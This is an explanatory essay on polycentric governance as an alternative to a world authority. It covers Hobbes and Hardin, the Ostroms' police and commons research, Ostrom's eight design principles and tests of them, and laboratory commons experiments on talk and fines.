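# Polycentric governance as an alternative to world government, from local commons to catastrophic AI risk

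## The tragedy of the commons, the case for a world authority, and the polycentric alternative

Under polycentric governance, many independent decision-making centres overlap and adjust to one another within shared general rules. Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, married political scientists at Indiana University, developed the idea from the 1960s onwards. Vincent first applied it to American cities. Elinor used it to explain how farmers and fishers look after shared land and water, work for which she won a share of the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. She later used it to argue that action on climate change need not wait for a global authority. Its main rival is the much older argument that people who share something valuable will ruin it unless somebody has the power to stop them, and that a danger to the whole planet therefore requires an authority with power over the whole planet. Some people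 now apply this older argument to catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence.

### From Hobbes to "Leviathan or Oblivion?"

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes imagined people living without any government. They are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. They compete because they want the same things, and because each fears attack, each has a reason to strike first. Promises do not help, since whoever keeps a promise first is at the mercy of the other side. Hobbes proposed that everyone submit to a sovereign, the Leviathan of his title, strong enough to make breaking an agreement worse for people than keeping it. He saw that kings stand towards one another much as people do without government, but he did not call for a ruler over them, because he thought that states hostile to one another still protect their own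 subjects' livelihoods.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the argument its modern form in "The Tragedy of the Commons", which *Science* published in 1968. His subject was population growth, but he illustrated it with a pasture open to all. Suppose ten herders share such a pasture. An extra animal earns its owner 10 but does 20 of damage, which all ten herders bear equally, at 2 each. The owner therefore gains 8. If all ten add an animal, each earns 10 but bears 20 of damage, and ends up 10 worse off.

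| | The other nine hold back | The other nine each add an animal |
|---|---|---|
| A herder who holds back | 0 | −18 |
| A herder who adds an animal | +8 | −10 |

Adding an animal leaves a herder better off by 8 in both columns, so a herder who cares only about income will add one whatever the neighbours do. Economists call this free riding, which means enjoying the benefit of others' restraint or effort without contributing. Hardin thought appeals to conscience make things worse because they penalise the people who listen. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and his everyday examples were taxes and parking fines. In the ten-herder pasture, any fine above 8 would remove the incentive to add an animal, as long as it was certain to be imposed.

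Hardin's phrase doesn't specify who has to agree, so ten herders voting on a fine would satisfy it. Ten years later, he was less accommodating. *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of Elinor Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, quotes him as writing that people must be "responsive to a coercive force outside their individual psyches", which he called a "Leviathan", after Hobbes.

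William Ophuls, an American political scientist, had already gone further in a 1973 essay, "Leviathan or Oblivion?". He argued that cooperation cannot solve environmental problems and that if humanity does escape the tragedy, "it will only be by recourse to the tragic necessity of Leviathan". In a 1977 book he extended the argument to nation states, which share the planet as herders share a pasture, with no authority above them to impose fines. He concluded that the world needs a government able to overrule them. Others at the time drew similarly stark conclusions. The economist Robert Heilbroner thought that ecological control might require "iron governments", perhaps military ones.

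### What the herders can do that the prisoners cannot

Game theorists usually write Hardin's story as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects in separate cells each do best by betraying the other. Elinor Ostrom accepted the mathematics but objected to how people used it. The suspects cannot change their situation because a district attorney has locked them up, whereas herders meet every day and can sometimes change the rules. *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (Ostrom, 2009) lists what the standard models assume: everyone knows all the payoffs, everyone decides alone and at the same moment, nobody talks, and nobody enforces agreements. Under these assumptions, the models predict no cooperation in a game with a known end.

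She also worked through the proposed cure. In her version, two herders earn 10 each if both hold back and nothing if both overgraze. A herder who overgrazes alone earns 11 and leaves the other with −1. A central authority then fines overgrazers 2. If it never errs, both hold back and earn 10 each. But an authority far from the meadow will sometimes miss an offender and sometimes fine an innocent herder. At 70 per cent accuracy, each herder again does better by overgrazing, and both end up with −1.4, which is worse than having no authority. Accuracy has to exceed 75 per cent for the scheme to work.

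That threshold depends on the fine being small. With a fine of 10 instead of 2, anything above 55 per cent accuracy would deter overgrazing, though wrongful fines could then cost an honest herder nearly half of his profit. Central control can therefore work in this example, but only if the sovereign has good enough information, which Hobbes's heirs tended to assume it would have.

Ostrom's alternative was a contract in which the herders negotiate a limit, each holding a veto, and pay someone to enforce exactly what they agreed. Both gain as long as each one's share of the enforcement cost stays under 10, and they can monitor each other for free while they work. She offered this as one solution among several. It still needs an enforcer who never fails. Herders can hire an arbitrator or go to court, but sovereign states have no such enforcer to hire, and much of the disagreement about applying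 her work globally stems from this difference.

Group size matters too. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that rational people will not serve a common interest unless their group is quite small or something compels them. Ostrom points out in *Reflections on the commons* that Olson left open what intermediate-sized groups would do, and that he defined them by how well members could notice one another's conduct rather than by how many members they had.

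### Fisheries, climates and sea walls

The pasture, like a fishery or an aquifer, is a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to keep people out and each user leaves less for the others. A public good, such as street lighting or a stable climate, is also open to everyone, but one person's use does not reduce what is left. People tend to take too much from common-pool resources and contribute too little to public goods, and climate change involves both problems. The atmosphere can absorb only a limited amount of carbon dioxide without dangerous warming, and every emitter uses up some of that capacity. Limiting emissions would preserve a stable climate, which benefits people whether or not they contribute, and Ostrom classed averting climate change as a public good.

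A second distinction, independent of this one, matters more for catastrophic risk. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that individual efforts can combine in different ways. Emissions are a summation problem, meaning that the outcome depends on the total of everyone's efforts. If nine out of ten equal polluters cut their emissions by half, the total falls by 45 per cent even if the tenth cuts nothing.

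Hirshleifer illustrated a weakest-link problem, in which the outcome depends on the least careful actor, with a low-lying round island divided into wedges like a cake. Each owner builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in over the lowest wall. If nine walls are three metres high and the tenth is one metre, the island has one metre of protection.

Hirshleifer's finding about the island was fairly hopeful. An owner who skimps on his wall floods himself along with everyone else, so the temptation to free-ride is weaker than in a summation problem, and neighbours may willingly match one another's walls. But this depends on every owner wanting to stay dry and being able to afford the bricks. One owner who is poor, reckless or mistaken about the tides sets the level of protection for everyone, however well the other nine cooperate. For someone like Ophuls, the case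 for a Leviathan is strongest in this situation.

### Many governments in one city

The word "polycentric" entered political science through an argument about American suburbs. In the 1950s a typical metropolitan area contained dozens of municipalities, counties, school boards and water districts. Reformers saw duplication and confusion and wanted to merge them. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren replied in the *American Political Science Review* that such an area was a "polycentric political system", with many centres of decision that were formally independent of each other. They treated whether such a system was chaotic as an empirical question. They argued that if the units compete, sign contracts, cooperate, and take their disputes to some common forum, they can behave coherently and predictably without a single authority in charge.

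Part of their reasoning was that public services cover areas of different sizes. A playground serves a few streets, while clean air has to be managed across a whole air basin, so a single boundary will be too large for one task and too small for another. A town can also choose a service and have someone else produce it. Lakewood, California, which became a city in 1954, bought most of its services, including policing, from Los Angeles County.

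In a 1972 essay Vincent Ostrom tightened the definition. The elements of a polycentric order act independently and adjust to one another "within a general system of rules". Michael McGinnis's *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice* (2016), a working paper from the Ostroms' institute, reduced the many later definitions to structure, process and outcome. The structure is a set of authorities with overlapping jurisdictions. The process is mutual adjustment, in which the authorities often make new formal or informal agreements. The outcome is a regular social order that handles each task at an efficient scale and leaves room for self-government.

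The last part of McGinnis's definition requires success, so an arrangement that fails is not fully polycentric. He acknowledges this and treats the full definition as an ideal. He argues that real systems tend to fall short of it in six ways: unequal power between the units, a bias towards small steps, great complexity, deep divisions, failures of coordination, and no clear standard of what the whole system is for. Citizens may also struggle to tell which official to blame. The bias towards small steps and the failures of coordination would be the most serious in an emergency.

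### What the police studies found

The reformers believed that many small governments waste money and serve people badly, a claim that can be tested with surveys and budgets. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues began testing it on the police in 1970. *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* (Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker 1976) reported that national bodies had proposed cutting the number of police forces in metropolitan areas by as much as 90 per cent, and that none of the major recommendations cited empirical evidence.

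The first study compared three small towns on the edge of Indianapolis, each with 18 to 25 officers, with three closely matched neighbourhoods just across the boundary, policed by a city force of more than 1,100 officers. Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks (1977) reported in *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* that the city force did no better on any indicator. People in its neighbourhoods were victims of crime more often, got help less often and waited longer for it. The towns got better results but also spent more, at $12.76 per resident, compared with the $10.72 that the researchers estimated the city spent in the matched neighbourhoods.

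Colleagues found the same pattern of service in Grand Rapids and Nashville. In the Chicago area, the team compared two poor Black villages with three similar neighbourhoods inside the city. Chicago spent about 14 times as much per resident on policing, but its residents were no more likely to report good experiences with the police. The results were more mixed in St. Louis, where the team studied 44 neighbourhoods in 1972. Forces of 11 to 76 officers did best at coming to people's aid. Seven of the nine neighbourhoods with the smallest forces had below-average rates of victimisation, compared with fewer than half of the others. The largest forces did best on one measure, as fewer of the residents they served knew someone the police had mistreated.

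These comparisons are of size, and small forces don't by themselves make a polycentric system, since they could ignore one another. When Ostrom and Parks reanalysed a national survey in 1973, they found some support for the reformers on this point, particularly on cost, when they counted the forces in a metropolitan area, but they found none when they counted forces per 100,000 people.

The next phase looked at how the forces worked together. *Policing Metropolitan America* (Elinor Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker, 1977) covered 1,454 agencies in 80 metropolitan areas. About nine in ten of those that ran patrols gave or received emergency help across their boundaries, and outright duplication was rare. Neighbouring forces divided the work. For example, a town's officers might patrol from eight in the morning until midnight, and the county sheriff would take over for the night. Laboratories are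 expensive, and only 83 agencies analysed crime evidence for all 80 areas. Small forces also kept a larger share of their officers on patrol. Ostrom and colleagues calculated that at ten in the evening the typical force of 5 to 20 officers had between a fifth and a quarter of them on the street, while the typical force of more than 150 had about an eighth.

The researchers warned that none of this proved that small forces protect people better. They came closest to testing polycentricity itself in a chapter by Parks and Ostrom in the National Institute of Justice's *Understanding Police Agency Performance* (1984). Parks and Ostrom used data on more than 400 forces to measure how many crimes each one cleared by arrest and how many patrol units it fielded for its resources. The most efficient forces in areas with many patrol agencies outperformed the most efficient in areas with few. They attributed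 this to chiefs, councillors and residents being able to see what neighbouring forces achieve and ask for the same. They called the result preliminary and said that it did not confirm this explanation.

The studies are good evidence against merging police forces on principle, but weaker evidence that having many centres itself improves performance.

### Neither anarchy, nor federalism, nor mere fragmentation

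All these police forces worked under state law and shared courts. By Ostrom's count, thirty states had statutes that explicitly let officers chase a suspect beyond their home boundary. Shared laws and courts distinguish a polycentric order from anarchy, in which no general rules bind the parties and no forum settles their disputes. It is uncertain whether the model extends from cities to sovereign states, because treaties and international courts are much weaker than their domestic equivalents.

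Federalism overlaps with polycentric governance but is not the same thing. A federal constitution divides powers between fixed levels of government, and a citizen normally lives under one unit at each level. Polycentric arrangements can include private associations, companies and single-purpose districts that overlap at the same level, and they may develop without anyone planning them. The Ostroms regarded the United States as both federal and polycentric, but a federation whose central government makes every important decision would not be polycentric.

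A fragmented system has the structure in McGinnis's definition but lacks the process, as when thirty agencies neither watch nor respond to one another. Small units also depend on the larger ones around them. Elinor Ostrom concluded, as McGinnis reports, that communities can keep governing themselves only inside a wider system with several ways of making decisions and resolving conflicts. One of the eight design principles she drew from long-lasting commons is nested institutions, in which smaller bodies work inside larger ones and each handles problems of its own scale.

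### Why look for an alternative to a world state

The simplest reason to consider alternatives to a world state is that one may never exist. Governments show no sign of giving up their armies and vetoes, as a world state would require, and they struggle to make much smaller concessions. More than 180 countries ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, but the United States did not. Ostrom feared that waiting for a global agreement could use up the time left to prevent disasters.

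The other reason is that a world state might be created and turn out badly, and people could not easily undo the choice. A world tyranny, unlike a national one, would have no foreign rivals to defeat or outperform it, and its subjects would have no border to flee across. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in a 2008 essay, "The Totalitarian Threat", that the example of freer and richer neighbours has helped to weaken totalitarian regimes, so a totalitarian world government could last far longer than any national one. Immanuel Kant also feared a universal monarchy, but he expected it to end in anarchy.

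Neither reason shows that a polycentric order can do the work of a world state. The police studies show that such an order improves when one town tries something, its neighbours see the result, and the better method spreads. This takes time and mistakes that people survive. A gradual risk, in which great harm builds up from many smaller events, may allow both. A sudden risk is one of great and irreversible harm from a single event, with little or no chance to correct course afterwards. If it is also a weakest-link problem, the least careful actor may set the odds for everyone. Can many overlapping authorities govern sudden risks, including those from advanced AI, or only gradual ones?

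## Local commons and Ostrom's eight design principles

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) studied real pastures, canals, fisheries and aquifers rather than an imaginary pasture. Some of these commons had lasted for centuries, while in others the users had depleted the resource or were fighting over it. She wanted to know what set the durable ones apart. For most cases she relied on other people's fieldwork, but she had sat in on meetings of the Los Angeles groundwater pumpers herself around 1960.

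### The pastures of Törbel

Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. The anthropologist Robert Netting, who described it in the 1970s, found that families owned their grain fields, gardens and hay meadows privately but held the summer pasture, the forests and the irrigation channels in common. In 1483 the villagers had signed articles founding an association to regulate the pasture and the forests. Buying land in Törbel did not give an outsider any right to the commons, and the existing members decided whether to admit him.

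The main grazing rule dates from 1517. No citizen may send more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed through the winter, so a family's hay limits how much of the shared grass it can use. A village official fined anyone who exceeded the quota and kept half of the money. The fines were substantial, but cheating was also hard because herdsmen looked after all the cows together and made the cheese, and each family's cows were counted at the start of the summer to work out its share of the cheese. The cattle owners met every year to elect officials, and they usually did repair work in proportion to the number of cows they sent.

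Netting reported that the villagers still enforced the rule of 1517 and that the land had stayed productive for centuries. The rules may not be the only reason, because late marriage, celibacy and emigration also limited the number of people who needed the pasture until the population grew in the nineteenth century.

### The water court of Valencia

Farmers around Valencia, in eastern Spain, share scarce water from the Turia river. The river feeds eight main canals, which irrigate 16,000 hectares of mostly tiny farms. Little rain falls there, and the river floods in some years and runs very low in others. In 1435, 84 farmers met in a monastery to approve written rules for two of the canals. Some of their customs were older than the Christian conquest of 1238. Ostrom estimated that the whole arrangement was at least 550 years old, and probably close to 1,000.

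In a normal season, the farmers along a canal take water in a fixed order. When a farmer's turn comes, he opens his gate and takes whatever his crops need, as long as he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he waits for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops in greatest need get priority. The farmers on each canal elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must own and farm land there. The syndic appoints guards to patrol the canal. Disputes go to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a court formed by the syndics of seven canals, which meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. The parties appear without lawyers. The syndic of the canal concerned stands aside, and the others question the parties in front of a crowd and decide immediately.

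Surviving books of fines from the farmland of Castellón, farther up the coast, where the farmers had a very similar system, record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Roughly 200 fines a year were for taking water illegally. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to steal, or 25,000 chances in total, which gives a recorded theft rate of 0.8 per cent. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the farmers would still have passed up about 97 per cent of their chances. Stealing water in a dry season could save a whole crop, and although the rules allowed heavy fines, offenders paid a few pennies at most.

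### The Los Angeles aquifers and the courts

A tragedy of the commons was under way in the groundwater beneath Los Angeles by the 1940s, and California law made it worse. People who owned land above an aquifer had first claim to its water, and companies that pumped it for use elsewhere were entitled only to the surplus. But a company that openly took more than the surplus for five years gained a right that outranked the landowners'. Nobody knew how big the surplus was, so lawyers advised their clients to pump as much as they needed and defend themselves later.

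The city of Pasadena pumped as much from the Raymond Basin as its 30 other users combined. After failing to negotiate a general cut, it sued the others in 1937. The court asked a state agency to survey the basin. The agency finished in 1943 and found that the pumpers were withdrawing 29,400 acre-feet a year, about a third more than the 21,900 that the basin could replace. (An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot.) The parties now had the same facts, and they knew that if they failed to agree, a judge would decide who had to cut back, under conflicting legal doctrines. Within six months, all but two of the 32 parties to the case had signed an agreement to cut by the same proportion. One of the two signed later. The other, a water company, never did, but in December 1944 the judge made the agreement binding on it too.

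Agreement was harder to reach in the West Basin, which lies next to the ocean. Seawater was already ruining the coastal wells, and the lawsuit that began in 1945 eventually named about 500 parties. The pumpers formed an association to share information and work out a settlement. Their interim agreement bound nobody until the holders of 80 per cent of the water rights had signed, so no one risked cutting back alone. They reached that share in 1954. The inland city of Hawthorne refused to join, increased its pumping and saved at least $100,000 while its neighbours bought expensive imported water. In 1961 a court order bound Hawthorne as well. The city appealed, lost and complied. The case had taken 18 years and cost about $3 million.

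A court-appointed official, the watermaster, checks the meters and publishes what each party has pumped. There is no fixed fine for exceeding a share, but any holder of a water right can take an offender to court. When the Moneta Water Company kept exceeding its share, the watermaster devoted several pages of an annual report to its conduct, and the company soon complied. By the time Ostrom wrote, the agreements in Raymond, West and the neighbouring Central Basin had run for 45, 35 and 27 years, and she judged the number of violations insignificant.

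The pumpers wrote the terms themselves, but public authorities took part in almost every step. The courts brought every pumper into the case, obtained the survey and were prepared to impose a division of the water. California paid a third of the cost of monitoring. A 1955 state law let residents create a special water district, and in 1959 residents of the West and Central basins voted about four to one to do so. The district taxes pumping and spends the money on refilling the aquifers, partly through wells that keep out seawater. Ostrom argued that the participants had used public institutions to impose limits on themselves, which was true of most of them but not of Hawthorne. Her two herders would have had to hire an enforcer, whereas California already had courts that could summon unwilling parties.

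The state's help was not always enough. In the desert of San Bernardino County, a water agency sued in 1966 to settle rights across a region with 15 aquifers, using the same laws as the West Basin case and a lawyer who had worked on it. The agency treated the whole region as a single basin, although a state report had found no water shortage in parts of it, and dealt mainly with the largest pumpers. The users had no voluntary association in which to argue about the facts. After several recall elections, the lawsuit ended in 1974 without limiting anyone's pumping.

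### How Mawelle lost its fishery to new nets

At Mawelle, on the southern tip of Sri Lanka, public officials helped to undo a local system for taking turns at fishing. Fishers there caught anchovies from the beach with nets half a mile long, and only two nets could operate at once. The owners used their nets in a fixed sequence to share the best places and hours. Three men were murdered in the village during the two years the anthropologist Paul Alexander spent there, but he never saw a dispute about whose turn it was.

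The sequence did not limit the number of nets. In 1933, when the village had 32 nets, a national law froze the number. Then a new road and an ice factory opened the market for fresh fish, prices quadrupled between 1938 and 1941, and by 1945 there were 71 nets. After repeated petitions from the fishers, an official agreed in 1946 to stop at 77, but people with influence could still get a net registered. In 1964 a businessman named David Mahattea took his case to the local member of parliament, and new registrations followed. The other fishers tried to shut out the newcomers by restarting the sequence just before the first new net was due. This led to a brawl at sea in 1966, and police then stayed for weeks to make sure 24 new nets got their turns.

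The beach could have supported 20 to 30 nets in regular use, but by 1971 there were about 100, each used an average of seven times a year. Ostrom stressed that the fishers knew what extra nets would do. They had no power to close the fishery, and the officials who did could gain votes, and perhaps bribes, by leaving it open.

### The eight principles

The rules in the successful cases differed too much to explain their success, so Ostrom looked for features that lay behind the rules. She found seven that all of the long-lasting institutions shared, and an eighth in the larger ones:

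1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. Rules that fit: they suit local conditions, and what people take out bears some relation to what they put in.
3. Collective choice: most people who live under the everyday rules can help to change them.
4. Monitoring: the people who check on the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of an offence.
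6. Conflict resolution: users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and nearby.
7. Recognition: outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Nested institutions: smaller bodies work inside larger ones.

She called the list speculative and did not claim that every item was necessary.

Boundaries matter because people who cannot keep others out have little reason to limit their own use. Others will take whatever they leave, as the older families of Mawelle discovered with fish. But a closed group can still ruin what it owns, so it also needs rules about use that suit the place. Alicante, south of Valencia, has stored water behind a dam since 1594, and its farmers can buy water by the hour at auction because they know roughly how much an hour will bring. The Turia had no large reservoir until 1951, so Valencia's farmers take turns instead. Users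 also have to find the rules worth following, which is why those who receive the most water in these systems pay the largest share of the fees.

Users who can change the rules can correct those that work badly. Ostrom thought it almost impossible in such settings to get the rules right on the first try, "or even after several tries". The communities she admired had revised theirs over generations of drought, flood and war. Learning this way is possible only if mistakes leave the resource and the community in good enough condition for another attempt.

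### Why neighbours keep watch, and why first penalties are small

Users find it harder to keep a rule during a drought than to agree to it. Many theorists doubted that users would police one another, because the person who confronts a thief bears the burden while everybody else shares the benefit. By this reasoning, monitoring is itself a public good, and users can free ride on it.

Ostrom replied that well-designed rules can make monitoring take almost no extra effort. In Valencia, the farmer next in line for water waits by his gate, where he can see whether the farmer before him is wasting it or keeping it too long. His presence discourages both. Some communities also reward monitors. In traditional Japanese villages, guards patrolled the common forests on horseback and could demand cash and sake from intruders and keep it.

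Monitoring also lets people see whether others are obeying a rule. Most people will obey if others do, but nobody wants to be the only one. Ostrom's two herders show how this kind of cooperation can last. Each earns 10 if both hold back, and one who overgrazes alone earns 11. Suppose they share the meadow year after year, and each holds back as long as the other does. Overgrazing in secret gains a herder 1, but if the neighbour finds out and overgrazes for a season in reply, both earn nothing and the cheat loses 10. On average, cheating therefore loses more than it gains once the chance of discovery exceeds one in ten, which is far below the accuracy that the distant authority needed.

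Actual villagers were more forgiving than this. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanoka took wood from the commons illegally. Almost everyone knew, but they kept quiet because they sympathised and expected the hardship to pass. People took only what they desperately needed, and the forest survived. Conditional cooperation can therefore tolerate a lot of cheating, as long as people believe the cheating is temporary and the resource can withstand it.

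The same reasoning explains the small first penalties. A normally honest farmer might break a rule only because he is having a desperate week. He learns from a light fine that people are watching, which also reassures him that they are watching everyone else. A heavy fine might turn him against the whole arrangement. In Hirano, another Japanese village, a guard once found thirty people, including the heads of leading families, cutting poles for their vegetables in a closed forest. They thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save the crop. They had to donate to the village school as a penalty. Repeat offenders faced far worse penalties, up to banishment.

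*Institutions should facilitate local forest governance*, an article in Forests News, recounts that light penalties surprised Ostrom at first. Her work on cities had led her to expect high ones, because offenders there are unlikely to be caught. Small fines work only where offenders are likely to be caught and people care what their neighbours think, so a community that lacks either condition cannot simply copy them.

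Some situations leave no room for leniency. When a severe drought struck the Japanese village of Shiwa, one farmer could do great damage to the others by breaking open a dike. The villagers did not trust even the guards, so every adult man patrolled the dikes every night, and the men watched one another until the emergency was over. This was close to a weakest-link problem, and the villagers solved it with total but temporary surveillance in an area small enough to walk around.

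### Disputes, recognition and nesting

Even honest people disagree about what a rule means. If each household must send one person for one day to clean the canal, households may disagree about whether a nine-year-old child is acceptable or whether four hours counts as a day. Ostrom used this example to show why users need an inexpensive place to settle disputes. If some families get away with sending children, the others will stop sending their strongest workers, and eventually nobody will clean the canal.

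Recognition matters because a rule-breaker who loses a local dispute can otherwise appeal to someone more powerful, as Mahattea did. Governments can also destroy local rules without meaning to. When Nepal nationalised its forests to protect them, villagers felt they had lost control and began stripping the trees. In 1978 the government began returning forest land to the villages, with encouraging results.

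Nesting deals with problems that spill over from one group to the next. Irrigators on each Valencian canal can manage their own turns, but all seven canals draw on one river, so after the Thursday court the syndics may meet again to decide when low-water rules begin for all of them. In the Philippines, nine irrigation societies jointly maintain a brush dam 100 metres long. Overgrazing was rare in the Swiss Alps, but one situation in which it occurred was when several villages shared a pasture without common rules above them.

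### Tests of the principles

Ostrom scored her own cases against the eight principles. The long-lasting institutions met every principle that applied to them, and none of the failures met more than three. Most of the successes are weak evidence for the principles, since she had drawn the principles from them. The Los Angeles basins and the failures are a fairer test, but there were only a few of them.

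A much larger one came twenty years later, when Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) gathered 91 studies that bore on the principles for *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They rated each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. The nine theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, which means that much of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork. The 31 studies that never mentioned the principles were at least as favourable as the rest, which makes it less likely that researchers were just finding what Ostrom had led them to look for.

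Cox and colleagues also coded 77 individual cases as successes or failures at managing the resource over the long term, leaving out cases with unclear results. They split three of the principles into two parts each. The table gives the share of successes and of failures that had each feature, counting only cases with enough information to tell.

| Feature | Successes that had it | Failures that had it |
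|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules suited to local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
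| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Cheap conflict resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Recognition by outside governments | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Nested institutions | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every feature was more common among the successes than among the failures. Having monitors who answer to the users distinguished the two groups best. Nesting distinguished them worst, and its result missed the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Most of the failures with data on nesting had nested institutions too. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to apply the principles to larger problems, because nesting is the principle that is supposed to connect small groups into large systems.

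These are still correlations, and many cases lacked information on several principles. Success may also help produce the features, since a thriving village may find it easier to pay guards and hold meetings. The features also tend to occur together, so it is hard to isolate what each contributes. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Success and Failure in the Commons*, therefore looked for combinations in 69 cases of irrigation, fishing and forestry. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which groups cases by shared conditions to identify the sets of conditions that go with success. Rules that fit local conditions, and benefits in proportion to contributions, mattered for all three kinds of resource. Clear limits on who could take part mattered more for resources that move, such as fish, while monitoring mattered more for those that don't. The study found no single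 combination that explained success, and the eight principles seem more useful as a checklist than as a formula.

The best evidence on enforcement comes from forests. In *Local Enforcement and Better Forests*, Gibson, Williams and Ostrom (2005) used data on 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries. Researchers followed the same procedures everywhere, measuring the trees as well as interviewing people. Groups that regularly monitored and punished rule-breaking tended to have forests in better condition, even after accounting for how well organised the groups were, how much they depended on the forest, and how strong their social ties were. An earlier version, *The importance of rule enforcement to local level forest management*, argued that regular enforcement is necessary for success, whatever the users or the forest are like.

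A later study of 95 community forests in India found the opposite pattern, with guards more common where the forest was in worse condition. The researchers, quoted by Cox and colleagues, thought villagers were hiring guards in response to the poor condition of their forests. If so, guards and forest condition can each affect the other, and a single survey of which groups have guards cannot separate the two effects.

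### Objections from survivorship, inequality and scale

Ostrom openly selected her oldest cases because they had endured while others had failed. A feature shared by survivors might also have been common among communities that vanished and left no records. The failures in her book, and the larger number in the 2010 review, partly answer this concern because they mostly lacked the features in question. They cannot show how often self-government succeeds, because researchers do not choose villages at random. Ostrom accepted this, saying her cases demonstrated "the feasibility (but obviously not the likelihood)" of durable self-government. *An Analysis of the Global Applicability of Ostrom's Design Principles* (Gari, Newton and colleagues, 2017) also lists the performance of young institutions among the gaps in earlier reviews.

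Critics also say that the principles overlook power. A few families may run a village assembly that exists only on paper, and a boundary that protects insiders does so at the expense of outsiders. A pasture may stay green for five hundred years because some people were never able to use it. Ostrom's own cases support the complaint. In Alicante a farmer needed 1.8 hectares to vote in the general assembly, but 63 per cent of farms were smaller than one hectare, so most were too small to carry a vote. Yet she scored Alicante as a place where most of those affected could help to change the rules. Barnett and colleagues (2020), in *Defining Success in the Commons*, point out that researchers have no agreed definition of success, that groups of users may disagree about whether an outcome is a success, and that social and ecological goals can conflict.

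Ostrom did not claim that local rules are always fair, or even efficient. Her defenders can add that distant governments are open to the same abuse, and Mawelle is a good example. This answers the suggestion that central control would be fairer, but it doesn't remove the inequality within a commons. None of the tests above was designed to measure who gained and who lost.

Differences among users make self-governance harder, but it can work beyond small groups of similar people. Ostrom blamed the collapse of the fishery at Bodrum, in Turkey, partly on the clashing interests of its 400 or so fishers, who ranged from trawler crews to charter-boat operators feeding their tourists. But the West Basin agreement covered cities, oil companies and water companies. *The riddle of when rules and rights conserve forests*, also in Forests News, describes work by Ostrom and her colleague Amy Poteete and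 reports that small, similar groups sometimes do better in forests, while large, varied ones do better at other times.

Most of the large successes in Ostrom's book were made up of smaller groups. The 13,300 farms of Murcia, also in eastern Spain, belonged to about 30 irrigation communities, which had their own guards and shared a court whose members were drawn from the communities by lot. In her 2009 paper on climate change, Ostrom still described the groups that had solved commons problems as small to medium in scale. Every community in *Governing the Commons* also lived under a government of some kind.

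## Laboratory commons, with and without enforcement or sudden collapse

Villagers who share a commons usually hold meetings, impose fines, have known each other for years and live under a state, so fieldwork can seldom show which of these keeps them from overusing it. In a laboratory, researchers can add these conditions one at a time. They can also let a group destroy its commons permanently, to see how people behave when they will have no chance to learn from the loss.

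### Covenants with and without a sword

Hobbes thought promises were worthless without a sword to enforce them. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested this in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992) by giving groups a simulated commons and varying whether members could talk and whether they could punish one another.

Ostrom (1999) sets out the payoffs in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*. Each session had eight players, who each received either 10 or 25 tokens per round, depending on the session, and divided them between two investments. One paid a safe 5 cents per token. The other, the commons, paid out 23X − 0.25X² cents when the group invested X tokens, and the players shared this in proportion to their contributions. Each token in the commons therefore earned 23 − 0.25X cents, so every extra token lowered the return on all the others.

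The group earns most with 36 tokens in the commons. Each token then earns 14 cents, nearly three times the safe return. But a player who moves one more token into the commons gains about 8 cents, while the other seven lose about 8 cents between them. Players who care only about their own earnings will keep adding tokens until the total reaches 64, or 8 each. At that level, the group's gain over the safe investment is only 39 per cent of the maximum. At 72 tokens the gain disappears, and beyond that everyone would earn more if nobody invested in the commons.

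The players knew that the session would end within two hours. For a game with a known end, standard theory predicts 64 tokens in every round, even if players can talk to or fine each other, because promises aren't binding and each player would rather leave the fining to others.

In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), Ostrom reported that groups that could not communicate did even worse than the theory predicted. Few individuals chose the predicted 8 tokens. Participants put more and more tokens into the commons until returns collapsed, then cut back, and increased their investment again when returns recovered.

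The researchers then changed the rules. Some groups could talk face to face, either once or before every round, but made their decisions in private. In other groups, players could see what each anonymous member had invested and could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine someone 10 to 80 cents. The remaining groups met first and decided whether to have fines and how large to make them. The table gives the results for players with 25 tokens, from Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*.

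| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk and no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| A discussion before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Imposed fines without talk | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, then imposed fines | 85% | 67% |
| Fines that the group chose after a discussion | 93% | 90% |

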